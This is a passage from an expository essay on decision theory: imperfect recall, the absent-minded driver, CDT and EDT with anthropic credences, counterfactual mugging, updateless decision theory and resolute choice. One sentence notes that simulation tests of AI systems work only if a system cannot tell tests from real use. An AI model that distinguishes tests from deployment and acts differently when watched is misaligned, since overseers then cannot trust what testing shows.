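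One can avoid the dispute by denying that the driver makes a decision at an exit. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, assume that players choose their strategies before a game starts and are committed to them. At an exit, the driver then only carries out what he decided in the bar. This assumption fits someone who programmed his car before leaving, but it doesn't explain why a driver who can still turn the wheel should treat his earlier decision as final.

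### A compatible policy can be a bad one

If a policy is best in advance, it is compatible with CDT combined with thirding, and with EDT combined with double halving. The converse is false. Suppose an agent will choose between A and B twice and can't tell the two occasions apart. Choosing A both times yields 3, choosing B both times yields 2, and choosing each once yields 0. If the agent chooses A with probability *p* each time, its expected payoff is 3*p*² + 2(1 − *p*)².

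| Policy | Value in advance | Compatible with CDT and thirding? | Compatible with EDT and double halving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Always B | 2 | Yes | No |
| A with probability 0.4 | 1.2 | Yes | No |

An agent that always chooses B would get 0 instead of 2 if it chose A once, so CDT gives it no reason to change. Choosing A with probability 0.4 is also compatible, even though it is the worst possible policy, because A and B are then worth the same given what the agent does on the other occasion: A is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and B is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This agent never acts against its preferences, but it gets less than half of the 3 it would get by always choosing A.

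EDT rejects both inferior policies, because the agent compares what it does now with using A on both occasions. Tewolde and colleagues note that if all of an agent's choices look the same to it, every policy compatible with EDT and double halving is also best in advance. This isn't true of the agent who goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. It can tell its two choices apart, so the test with EDT lets it change only one at a time, and always going left is compatible. A similar example in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a compatible policy can be worse than the best one by any margin. Raising the payoff for choosing A twice from 3 to a million gives the agent no reason to stop choosing B.

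### Suspecting that one is a simulation

Causal decision theorists can use the same approach to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor might predict the agent's choice by simulating the agent. The simulated agent would see the same boxes and reason the same way, so an agent looking at the boxes couldn't be sure it was the real one.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with an agent that gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

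0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

So CDT favours one-boxing, as long as a simulated agent would care about how much the real one wins.

If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, one-boxing is worth $750,000 in advance and two-boxing $251,000. One can model this predictor as tossing a coin, then filling the box at random after heads and running a simulation of the agent after tails. The agent is then in Beauty's position, since it chooses once after heads and twice after tails. If the agent is a thirder, its credence that it is the simulation is 1/3, so one-boxing is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667. A halfer's credence would be 1/4, which also favours one-boxing here.

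Other people's behaviour can depend on the agent's in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues imagine identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, so she has to decide twice, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both are silent, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both testify and 0 if only Theodora does.

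Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea stays silent with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to stay silent each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea for each decision, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Her two decisions would then involve six simulated Dorotheas in addition to the real one, so under thirding Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation is 6/7.

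CDT then finds three policies acceptable. Dorothea can always testify (worth about 2.08 in advance), stay silent with probability about 0.36 (worth about 1.68), or stay silent with probability about 0.88 (worth about 2.19). The second is the worst possible policy, and the third is the best.

An exact model of this kind exists only for some forms of dependence. Cooper and colleagues therefore generalise thirding so that it no longer requires simulations. The more strongly the behaviour of some part of the agent's surroundings responds to small changes in the agent's policy, the more credence the agent gives to being that part. They prove that if the response is always smooth, the policy that is best in advance is compatible with CDT.

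But it is doubtful that an agent should believe this. If a predictor relied on the agent's DNA, it would be strange for the agent to suspect that it was itself the prediction. For every such problem, infinitely many sets of these credences support the same policies, so the credences look more like a way of getting the right answer than like beliefs based on evidence. "Best in advance" also means best by EDT's standards. If the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist choosing a policy at any time after that would choose two-boxing.

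The method can fail when a tiny change in policy causes a jump in the response. Suppose the transparent box holds $1,000, and the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 0.5 and otherwise leaves it empty. The best policy is to one-box with probability exactly 0.5, which is worth $1,000,500. For CDT to accept this policy, the agent's credences must make the two acts equally good. If the transparent box held $2,000 instead, the best policy would be the same, but the agent would need a different credence that it is a simulation. The amount of money in a box shouldn't affect that credence.

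Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with sudden jumps, no way of forming beliefs that meets three conditions makes the best policy compatible with CDT. The agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, it must think that its act makes the same act by that copy more likely, and it must give no credence to situations that have no chance of occurring.

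### How hard it is to find these policies

A forgetful agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of its acts, such as 4*p* − 3*p*² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that one can also turn any polynomial into a decision problem for a forgetful agent. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial, which makes the problem NP-hard.

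Policies compatible with CDT and thirding are easier to find. They are the policies that no small change in any permitted direction improves at first, so the agent can search for one by repeatedly making small improvements to its policy. It can also check a policy by comparing individual acts. To check a policy against EDT, it has to compare every possible randomisation, and no simple method is known.

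| What the agent looks for | Very high precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any policy reaches a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A policy compatible with EDT and double halving | Hard, even with two acts at each choice | Efficient if the number of acts at each choice is limited |
| A policy compatible with CDT and thirding | Hard, but probably less so than for EDT | Efficient |

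These results concern finding any compatible policy, regardless of its value. Deciding whether some policy compatible with CDT reaches a given value is again NP-hard. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proved that policies compatible with CDT still always exist when several agents interact. Policies compatible with EDT may not exist in that setting.

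In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested several methods on 61 decision problems. Some problems represented AI systems that developers test in simulations. Such tests are informative only if the system can't tell a test from real use or remember earlier tests. Other problems represented systems that must delete private information. A leading commercial program that looks for the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. A method called regret matching, which favours acts that would have done better in earlier rounds, found policies compatible with CDT. It was often many times faster than standard hill-climbing, and its policies were at least as good.

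Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues asked in 2024 whether such results make CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The results do give such an agent a practical reason to look for policies compatible with CDT. But these policies are easier to find partly because the test is easier to pass, and an agent that stops at the first policy it finds may end up always choosing B.

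## Should an agent pay for the sake of outcomes it knows did not happen?

The absent-minded driver learns nothing new about how his trip will end when he reaches an exit. In other cases, an agent learns before she acts that the outcome that made a policy attractive didn't happen. Vladimir Nesov described the best-known case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post on the online forum LessWrong. In it, a predictor that the agent knows is honest and reliable tosses a fair coin.

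- If it lands tails, he asks her for $100.
- If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails.

The agent hears about this only after the toss, when the predictor tells her the coin landed tails and asks for the money. She will never meet him again, and she gains nothing by paying.

If her utility is proportional to money, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. But once she knows that the coin landed tails, she should refuse according to both CDT and EDT. Paying can't bring about a reward, so a causal decision theorist keeps her $100. An evidential decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is a sign that the million is there. Paying the predictor is likewise a sign that he would have rewarded her after heads, but she now gives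 heads a probability of zero, so this adds nothing to the expected value of paying.

The two theories differ if the agent can choose her policy earlier:

| When she settles what to do after tails | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines her | Pay | Pay |
| After he has examined her, but before she learns the result | Refuse | Pay |
| After she learns that the coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse |

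In the middle row, the causal decision theorist treats the prediction as fixed, so a policy of paying has a one-half chance of costing her $100 and no chance of gaining her anything.

An agent who knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract that made her lose $1,000 if she refused to pay, but Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the deal too late.

A causal decision theorist might also pay if she suspected that she was the predictor's simulation, just as that suspicion can lead her to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But then she doesn't know that the reward is out of reach, whereas the puzzle is about an agent who is certain that she is real.

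*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent version of the puzzle that doesn't need a superhuman predictor. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob can't see her face, but he knows how she thinks. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it, whereas if she hides it, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she gets a high card. Always showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while hiding every card costs her 25.

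### How large must the reward be?

Call the reward after heads *R*. Whether paying is the better policy depends on how the agent values gambles:

| How she values gambles | Paying is better in advance if | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, proportional to money | 0.5 × R − 0.5 × 100 > 0 | Above $100 |
| Expected utility, logarithmic, with wealth of $1,000 | 0.5 × ln(1,000 + R) + 0.5 × ln(900) > ln(1,000) | Above about $111.11 |
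| Risk-weighted expected utility, with r(p) = p² | −100 + 0.5² × (R + 100) > 0 | Above $300 |

With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar matters less the richer she is. The condition in that row is equivalent to 900 × (1,000 + *R*) > 1,000,000. The last row uses the same risk function as the cautious agent in Raiffa's tree.

If the reward is $200, the first two agents would choose a policy of paying and the third a policy of refusing. All three judge policies from before the toss, so adopting that point of view doesn't by itself settle whether to pay.

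### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), published a few months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai proposed a theory under which the agent should pay, now called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai models an agent as a program that takes in everything the agent has observed and remembers, and returns an action. For each action, the agent considers how all the ways the world might be, weighted by its original probabilities, would go if the program returned that action in response to its present input. It never sets a world's probability to zero, even when its observations have ruled that world out.

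Such an agent still responds to evidence. After a positive test result, the prospector would value drilling at 10.6 by Dai's method and 25.9 by updating, but she would drill either way. She can ignore the worlds with a negative result, because what she does after a positive result doesn't affect them. Dai gives the example of an agent that predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white. After one red ball, it gives the next ball a 4/9 chance of being red, as a Bayesian would.

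In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to count the worlds where the coin landed heads, because what the predictor does there depends on what the program would return after tails. Averaged over heads and tails, paying is worth $4,950.

Dai later revised the theory because an agent that chooses one response at a time may fail to coordinate its responses. Suppose it sees how a coin landed and can ask for $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If it expects to ask for $10 after one result, asking for $10 is also best after the other. It is then stuck with $10, like the forgetful agent that always chooses B.

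The revised theory compares whole policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it in two steps. Before using any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of each policy *f*:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here *E* is a possible history of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the utility of *E*. When an input arrives, the agent does what the best policy prescribes for that input.

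### How updateless choice differs from resolute choice

A resolute agent keeps to a plan she has adopted, but in Nesov's case she has none, because she had never heard of the predictor before the coin landed. An updateless agent pays even without a plan. She only needs to know which policy would have been best by her original probabilities, and she can work that out for the first time when the predictor asks for the money. If both agents had known about the deal beforehand, both would have planned to pay and would have paid.

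Under Gauthier's version of resolve, however, the agent does not have to pay after tails, even if she planned to. Paying would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never adopted the plan, and under his condition she need not follow a plan in that case. For the same reason, the farmer whose threat has failed does not have to carry it out.

Updateless choice is closer to Machina's proposal, since his agent also considers the branches that didn't occur, whether or not she planned ahead. But Machina proposes this for agents who care about the gamble as a whole, whereas Dai's agent may be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. A branch that didn't occur matters to her only because someone in it responds to what she would do in the actual one.

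Whether the updateless agent acts against her preference depends on what we count as her preference. If it is the ranking she would reach from her current beliefs, she prefers to keep the $100 but pays anyway. If it is the ranking she actually uses to decide, she prefers to pay, and her policy and preference don't conflict. But they agree only because she ranks her options as if the evidence had ruled nothing out.

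### Who receives the benefit

Abram Demski, who has written about updateless choice, distinguishes two kinds of case. In "all-upside" cases, the agent who acts is the one who gains. In "mixed-upside" cases, the gain goes to another possible version of the agent that she no longer believes exists.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can benefit from her own policy. She has more computing power than the predictor, so she can work out what he predicted before she chooses. If she does this and then takes whatever pays more, she will take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so he leaves the opaque box empty. If she instead settles on one-boxing before she does the calculation, he can foresee that too, and she gets the million. The traveller in Parfit's desert also benefits from her own policy, because it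 has already brought her to the city when she pays.

A small change to counterfactual mugging makes the policy of paying profitable however the coin lands. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 after either result, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other one. An agent who always pays gains $9,900, and one who always refuses gains nothing. The agent can see that paying is a good policy for her without caring about a branch that never happened. This reason doesn't apply to Nesov's version, where an agent who pays after tails ends up $100 poorer than one who refuses.

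Blackmail can be a mixed-upside case. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a blackmailer releases a computer virus if he predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose payment costs her 10, the virus does damage worth 50, and he predicts correctly 90% of the time. A policy of paying costs 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and a policy of refusing costs 0.1 × 50 = 5. But if he wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, he releases the virus, and she loses 50 by refusing instead of 10 by paying. Her policy usually prevents blackmail, but that doesn't help her now. She is in much the same position as Parfit's islander, who must decide whether to die over a coconut.

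An agent could therefore accept updateless reasoning where she herself benefits from it and reject it where she doesn't. Demski finds it plausible that the two kinds of case need separate treatment. One can show the agent that she does better in an all-upside case, but in a mixed-upside case that claim depends entirely on the probabilities she began with.

### The agent knows the money is lost

The agent who pays after tails gives up $100 knowing she will get nothing for it. Defenders of paying ask her to imagine the other visit, in which the predictor tells her the coin landed heads and he would have given her $10,000 if she were someone who paid. She would then wish she were. Since both visits were equally likely, they argue, she should want to be someone who pays now too, and so she should pay. Parfit's reply to Gauthier also applies here. She may have had good reason to become someone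 who pays, but it doesn't follow that she has good reason to pay.

A reader of Nesov's post compared the problem to a more familiar case. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. The agent is away, so a friend buys one of the tickets for her. It loses, and he asks her for the $100. Most people would pay him even though the ticket lost. But the friend has spent $100 on her behalf and will bear the loss if she refuses, whereas the predictor has spent nothing. She may also want him to do her such favours again.

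*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) makes the bolder claim that an agent can act as though there were no fact about which of the situations compatible with her reasoning she is in. On this view, her decision affects both the heads and tails branches, which keep equal weight, so paying wins more money overall. This explains how UDT implies that she should pay, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about what actually happens.

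Demski makes a concession to the agent who refuses to pay in *Coherent Care* (2026). The essay starts from the idea that an agent's decisions should serve a shared purpose. But that purpose may depend on facts she hasn't yet learned, which could include how the coin landed. She may then refuse to pay because she wants good outcomes in the real world, not in one where the coin landed the other way. Demski says the details of this picture are still uncertain. If it is right, agents who pay and agents who refuse needn't disagree about any fact. They disagree about whether the probabilities they held before learning the result should still determine whose gains count.

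The difference is harder to ignore when the stakes are higher. In another reader's version, the predictor would have revealed something of enormous benefit to humanity after heads, but the coin landed tails and he asks the agent to kill fifteen people. If the benefit is large enough, then by the same calculation the agent should kill them, even though nobody gains anything from their deaths. Moral rules against killing explain part of the reluctance, but many people who would give up $100 for a reward that never existed would probably still refuse to kill fifteen people for one.

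### The answer depends on the prior

Paying is the better policy because the calculation gives heads a probability of 0.5. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the question of where that number comes from. The agent first heard about the toss when she learned its result, so she never thought the coin had an even chance of showing heads. She has to reconstruct a prior, the probabilities she would assign before taking the evidence into account.

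Other possibilities in the agent's prior can reverse the verdict. In one reply to Nesov, a second being gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the predictor. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability *q* to meeting this being and 1 − *q* to meeting the predictor.

- The policy of paying is worth (1 − *q*) × 4,950.
- The policy of refusing is worth *q* × 10,000.

Paying is better only if *q* is below about 0.33. If the two meetings were equally likely, refusing would be worth $5,000 and paying $2,475, so an updateless agent should refuse. She should refuse even though she is facing the predictor and not the second being, because an updateless agent doesn't use that evidence to discard the other possibility.

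Demski generalises the problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose an agent knows she lives on Earth, but her prior gave her an even chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to update on evidence. If the reward is large enough, UDT requires her to refuse to pay the predictor, because paying would violate the policy the lizards reward. Agents need broad priors to learn what kind of world they are in, and a broad prior will contain many worlds as strange as the lizards'. The usual claim that UDT recommends paying therefore assumes that no other possibility in the prior changes which policy is best.

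It is also unclear how far back the prior should go, and Cole Wyeth reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that advocates of updateless choice disagree about it. The strongest view, according to Wyeth, is that an agent should honour every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible point, perhaps even before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. The agent would then base everything it did on that prior, including any mistakes in it.

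The problem is harder if the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, because an agent who has calculated the digit can see that the other result was never possible. To pay, she has to choose her policy as if she hadn't done the calculation. In 2017, Demski proposed choosing a policy after a short calculation and letting that policy use the results of a longer one. The agent then pays whenever the short calculation can't determine the digit. If she calculates less before choosing, she will accept more such offers, but she will base her policy on cruder beliefs. Demski gives no principled rule for how much she should calculate before choosing.

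Wyeth would rather have an agent use EDT to choose among policies, based on everything it knows now. The agent would commit to paying in any mugging it could foresee, but it wouldn't pay if it had seen the coin land before it could commit. This keeps much of the benefit without binding the agent permanently to old mistakes. But it only partly solves the problem, because an agent that is free to bind itself may do so early, when it knows very little.

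CDT and EDT avoid these questions because they require only the agent's present beliefs, plus causal information for CDT. In *Coherent Care*, Demski defends UDT but considers its need for a prior a real drawback.

### Learning and correcting a bad prior

Suppose the predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100, always because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, he would have brought $10,000 each week to an agent who would have paid that week after tails. Judged before the toss, paying on any visit is worth as much as paying on the first, so an updateless agent pays every time. After a hundred weeks, she has spent $10,000 because of a toss whose result she has known since the first visit. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by then.

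One remedy is for the agent to update slowly. She chooses by old probabilities but eventually takes each piece of information into account. She would pay for this toss for a while and then stop. She could still pay when the predictor tossed a new coin, because she wouldn't yet have updated on that result. Demski offers this to show what learning requires and doesn't fully endorse it.

A defender of UDT can object that an agent who expects to update will want to commit herself to not updating, so the old conflict between policy and action returns. The defender can add that an agent who follows UDT gives up money in her actual situation only when she has a good reason to. Demski answers that such a reason is only as good as the prior it comes from. Suppose the designers of a machine want it to act on human beliefs, but they can't tell which of two priors represents those beliefs. If one prior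 would lead to disaster, they will want the machine to learn which is right and then stop giving weight to the other. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they should have.

Another suggestion is to treat the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. The agent in the tails world gains nothing from a single mugging, so it would agree to pay only as part of a wider deal that sometimes favoured it. It might agree to pay once or twice but not every week forever. Demski offers only a rough sketch of how this would work.

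*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) makes a more precise proposal for agents who discover possibilities they had never thought of. Such an agent revises her prior to what it should have been from the start, then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior. In the paper's example, Alice and another driver are heading straight for each other. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he doesn't, and −10 if they crash. She believes he can predict her policy and will swerve if she isn't going to, so she plans never to swerve. But he keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

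Suppose she decides she should have given such reckless drivers a probability of 0.2. Never swerving is then worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Swerving if he keeps coming is worth −1, because a driver who predicted this policy would keep coming too. So she swerves. With a revised probability of 0.05, never swerving would be worth −0.5, and she would drive on even though she is almost certainly about to crash, since a predictor would have swerved by now. In both cases she revises her prior but remains updateless about what the other driver did.

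Her open-mindedness also lets others exploit her. An ordinary driver who knows that she will revise her prior can keep coming to make her think of reckless drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, when she could have had 0 by sticking to her original plan. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by her revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the revised prior, since an agent who ignores new possibilities will crash into any driver who really is reckless.

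Revising the prior in this way helps an agent who had overlooked a possibility. If she had thought of it but given it an unreasonable probability, she also needs better principles for setting priors, which Macé and colleagues leave for further work. An open-minded agent may still pay Nesov's predictor, because she always knew that a fair coin could land tails, and learning that it did gives her no reason to revise her prior.

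## Can an agent knowingly choose what it prefers less?

An agent who pays Nesov's predictor after tails hands over $100 that she could have kept. Many economists would say she must have preferred to pay, because they define preference as a pattern of choice. If they are right, an agent who freely follows a policy always does what she prefers, and it makes no sense to ask whether she can rationally follow it while preferring a different action.

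No single choice can refute this view, but it requires an agent's choices to be consistent. DesRoches states the usual condition in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*: if one choice reveals a preference for *x* over *y*, no other choice may reveal a preference for *y* over *x*. An agent who drinks Kavka's toxin violates this condition, because she would refuse the same toxin if she hadn't earlier intended to drink it. An economist could reply that drinking after having intended to is a different option from simply drinking. But the economist then has to explain why a past intention should distinguish two options with the same consequences, which is the original question restated.

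Behavioural economists have mostly given up the view that people are better off with whatever they choose. DesRoches discusses Joe, who has to pick cake or fruit in a cafeteria. Joe is more likely to take the cake if it is at the front of the display, and he may regret it later when he looks in the mirror. Many behavioural economists would say that he truly preferred the fruit and made a mistake, which makes sense only if what a person chooses can differ from what they prefer. Their critics reply that Joe cares about his health but also thinks spontaneity has a place in life. They ask why his judgement in front of the mirror should count for more than his judgement at the counter.

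### Liking an outcome and judging it better

Even if preference differs from choice, "preference" has two meanings. It can mean that someone likes one outcome more than another because she would enjoy it more or gain more from it, or that she judges one option better after considering everything that matters to her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the word in the second sense.

People often do things they dislike, such as going to the dentist, and this is not puzzling. It is harder to say whether someone who follows a policy also acts against her overall judgement.

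| Case | Against liking? | Against overall judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops after one beer | Yes | Only if temptation has changed her judgement as well as her desires |
| The self-torturer stops at setting 15 | Yes | Yes, if he compares 15 with 16; no, if he compares 15 with 1,000 |
| An agent drinks the toxin | Yes | Yes, unless she thinks that having intended to drink is a good enough reason to do so |
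| An agent pays Nesov's predictor after tails | Yes | Yes, if she judges by her present beliefs; no, if she judges by her original probabilities |

The self-torturer may also judge settings one at a time, without ranking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Andreou that instrumental rationality depends partly on such judgments, for example that one outcome is acceptable and another is not. If so, he can stop at 15 because it is acceptable, even though he prefers 16.

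The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even though they prefer something else. Hausman disagrees because he thinks a commitment affects what people do only by affecting their overall judgement, so someone who keeps a promise prefers, all things considered, to keep it.

Messerli and Reuter, in *Decisions Against Preferences*, tried to test whether people knowingly choose what they prefer less. In their online survey, completed by 115 people, two of three groups imagined that they had agreed to help a colleague or an acquaintance move furniture. On the morning of the move, friends invite them to a lake for a sunny day. Participants rated the value of each option from 0 to 10, all things considered, and then said what they would do. About 31% of those who chose to help had rated the lake higher. The control group, which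 chose between a beach holiday and a city trip, showed a significantly different pattern of answers.

The helpers may have rated only how pleasant each day would be, so Messerli and Reuter ran a second study with 98 people and told them first to weigh every positive and negative aspect of an option. Among those who chose to help, 37% in the acquaintance version and 26% in the colleague version still rated the lake higher. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The example in the instructions was a trip to Europe, with good food as a positive and jet lag and a missed meeting as negatives, and it mentioned no promises or obligations. Participants could still have taken "value" to mean what the day would be worth to them.

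Another explanation comes from Joseph Heath's theory of rule-following, in which people rank options by adding how much they want the outcome to how appropriate they find the action. If the lake scores 9 for its outcome and 1 for appropriateness, while helping scores 5 and 8, helping ranks higher, with 13 to the lake's 10. A helper could truthfully rate the lake higher as an outcome and still do what she ranks first overall.

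### What separates resolve from weakness of will

People who give in to temptation often seem to choose what they judge worse. Messerli and Reuter quote the philosopher Donald Davidson's definition, on which a weak-willed agent acts intentionally, believes she could do something else, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Their example is Larry, who believes he should stay faithful to his girlfriend but tries to seduce his flatmate.

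An agent also fits this definition if she drinks the toxin while judging that it would be better not to. So if weakness of will is possible, she can knowingly choose what she prefers less. But hardly anyone thinks Larry is rational, so a defender of resolve has to explain how the toxin drinker differs from him. Andreou describes the difficulty as a dilemma about commitment. Committing to an option seems redundant if the agent prefers it anyway, and irrational if she doesn't.

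One answer is that she exercises an ability that Larry doesn't. Cohen and Handfield distinguish three capacities that practical rationality requires: judging what is best, forming the intention to do it, and sticking to an intention. Larry fails at the second, while the resolute agent succeeds at the third. Exercising a capacity takes more than getting the right result. Someone who has learned pi to 167 decimal places doesn't exercise his memory if a device in his brain makes him recite the digits. Similarly, Ulysses doesn't show resolve by sailing past the Sirens if only the ropes keep him on board.

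But an agent can also use this capacity badly. In a case Cohen and Handfield discuss, Rosemary is pregnant and judges that she should not have an abortion, but decides to have one anyway. At the clinic she changes her mind because she is afraid of the pain. They count her as weak-willed both times, although the second failure leads her back to what she thinks best. If she had kept to her decision, she would have shown resolve in doing what she judged wrong. The capacity therefore explains how an agent can follow a policy against her judgement, but it does not explain when she should do so.

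Another answer is that the plan itself gives her a reason. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff discusses Howard Sobel's milder version of the toxin puzzle. Someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand over a pencil later, and you get the nickel whether or not you hand it over. Mintoff thinks a rational agent could form this intention. If so, handing over the pencil must have become rational, because a rational agent doesn't intend to do irrational things. Kavka would deny that a rational agent could form the intention, however small the stakes.

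But if the plan supplies a reason that outweighs the slight bother of handing over the pencil, the agent now prefers to hand it over. The conflict between plan and preference can remain only if the plan does something other than add a reason to one side. Andreou says that a commitment excludes some options from consideration. Someone committed to teaching a class this morning, for example, doesn't weigh teaching against going to the gym. She might think the gym would be better and still not consider it an option. But if she asks why she should keep excluding it, she needs a further argument.

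In his later essays on temptation, Bratman suggests that resolve can work by changing the preference itself. He supposes that a planning agent wants to govern her own life over time as well as at each moment, so she cares now whether her actions fit her earlier intentions. When Ann is considering a second beer, this concern can make her prefer her book again, and she stops at one beer because of what she now cares about. This explains why keeping a resolution need not feel like obeying someone else. The account works less well if Ann doesn't care much about governing herself over time, or if she wants the beer more.

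DesRoches gives a similar account of Joe in the cafeteria. Joe is committed to his health, which he believes he has good reason to pursue, and this commitment changes little from day to day. When he takes the fruit, he expresses a preference based on that commitment, which he still has even if he thinks at the counter that the cake would be better.

### The planner and the chooser

Andreou surveys several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some philosophers, like Holton, defend not reconsidering a resolution. Others, like Gauthier, assess ways of deliberating and allow the agent to act against her preference if the best way of deliberating requires it. Andreou says that if such arguments succeed, binding oneself with ropes or penalties may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the benefits of self-control. A rational agent could resolve to act and follow through, and would need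 such measures only to make up for irrational failures of resolve.

One of her examples is a worker who wants a comfortable retirement but would rather leave the saving to her earlier and later selves. Suppose she will receive 100 pay cheques. Saving from one of them reduces the pleasure of the self who receives it by 1, and adds comfort in retirement that each of her selves values at 0.5. Each self values the result at 100 × 0.5 − 1 = 49 if they all save, and at 0 if none do. But whatever the others do, each self gains 0.5 by spending her own money. If she always does what she prefers on payday, she reaches retirement with no savings.

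Joe can bind himself by drinking a litre of water before he enters the cafeteria, because thirst causes most of his cravings. DesRoches thinks Joe should be resolute instead, since he would then eat the same healthy lunch without the discomfort. This advice helps only if Joe can trust himself to keep to his plan at the counter.

José Luis Bermúdez thinks that advice to be resolute comes from the wrong point of view. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* (2010), he argues that decision theory has to guide choices as well as assess them. Resolute choice looks compelling from a different perspective than the one an agent has to act from. For example, someone comparing whole plans can see that the worker does best by always saving, but the worker decides on payday, when spending looks better.

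This objection counts more against drinking the toxin than against saving. On payday, the worker still prefers saving every time to never saving, so she still has a reason to consider the whole plan, even if that reason doesn't settle what to do with this pay cheque. The agent with the toxin can remember why drinking it was part of a good plan, but she has nothing left to gain from the plan. Fumagalli calls philosophers "globalists" if they assess her by her payoff over the whole problem, and "localists" if they count only what follows from the present choice. Bermúdez's objection is that a globalist assessment gives her no guidance when she needs it.

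Some philosophers would reject the demand for guidance at each moment. Bruxvoort thinks moral philosophers have too quickly adopted the economist's assumption that an agent's situation at each moment determines what is most rational for her to do then. But the agent still has to decide whether to pick up the glass, and rejecting the assumption doesn't by itself give her a reason to pick it up.

### Is "follow the policy" an option?

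On her first payday, the worker might try to choose between always saving and never saving. Whether she can do so depends on what counts as an option. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) proposes that something is an option for an agent only if some decision available to her would make it true. Without this condition, decision theory could imply that a hiker at a junction should fly away, if flying had the highest expected utility.

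By this test, always saving is an option for the worker now only if deciding on it now would make her save on later paydays. If she will reconsider each time and do what she then prefers, she can choose now only whether to save this month. But if she is good at maintaining her intentions, one decision may make her save on a hundred paydays. Two workers with the same wages and tastes can therefore have different options. A sophisticated agent and a resolute one may agree about which policy would be best and differ only in which policies they can bring about by deciding.

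This explains how a whole policy can be an option early on, but doesn't help at the last payday. Schwarz treats eating a berry and eating a blueberry as the same act when the berry happens to be a blueberry. Saving from the last pay cheque and completing a policy of always saving are likewise the same act, so calling it "following the policy" doesn't change its consequences.

Andreou warns against describing actions too narrowly, because what someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. A worker who puts money aside this month may be providing for her retirement, but we can tell only if we know what she is disposed to do next. So she can reasonably consider more than one month's saving at a time. This point is less help to the agent with the toxin, who has already been paid.

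### Experiments on planning under risk

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, the economists Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) studied how people behave when a plan and a later preference may conflict. They tested four principles of choice over time by giving different groups different versions of a decision tree, with real money at stake. The results violated what they call timing independence, the principle that an agent should choose the same option whether she commits herself before facing a risk or decides after surviving it. Because the experiment compared groups, it doesn't show that any particular person made a plan and abandoned it.

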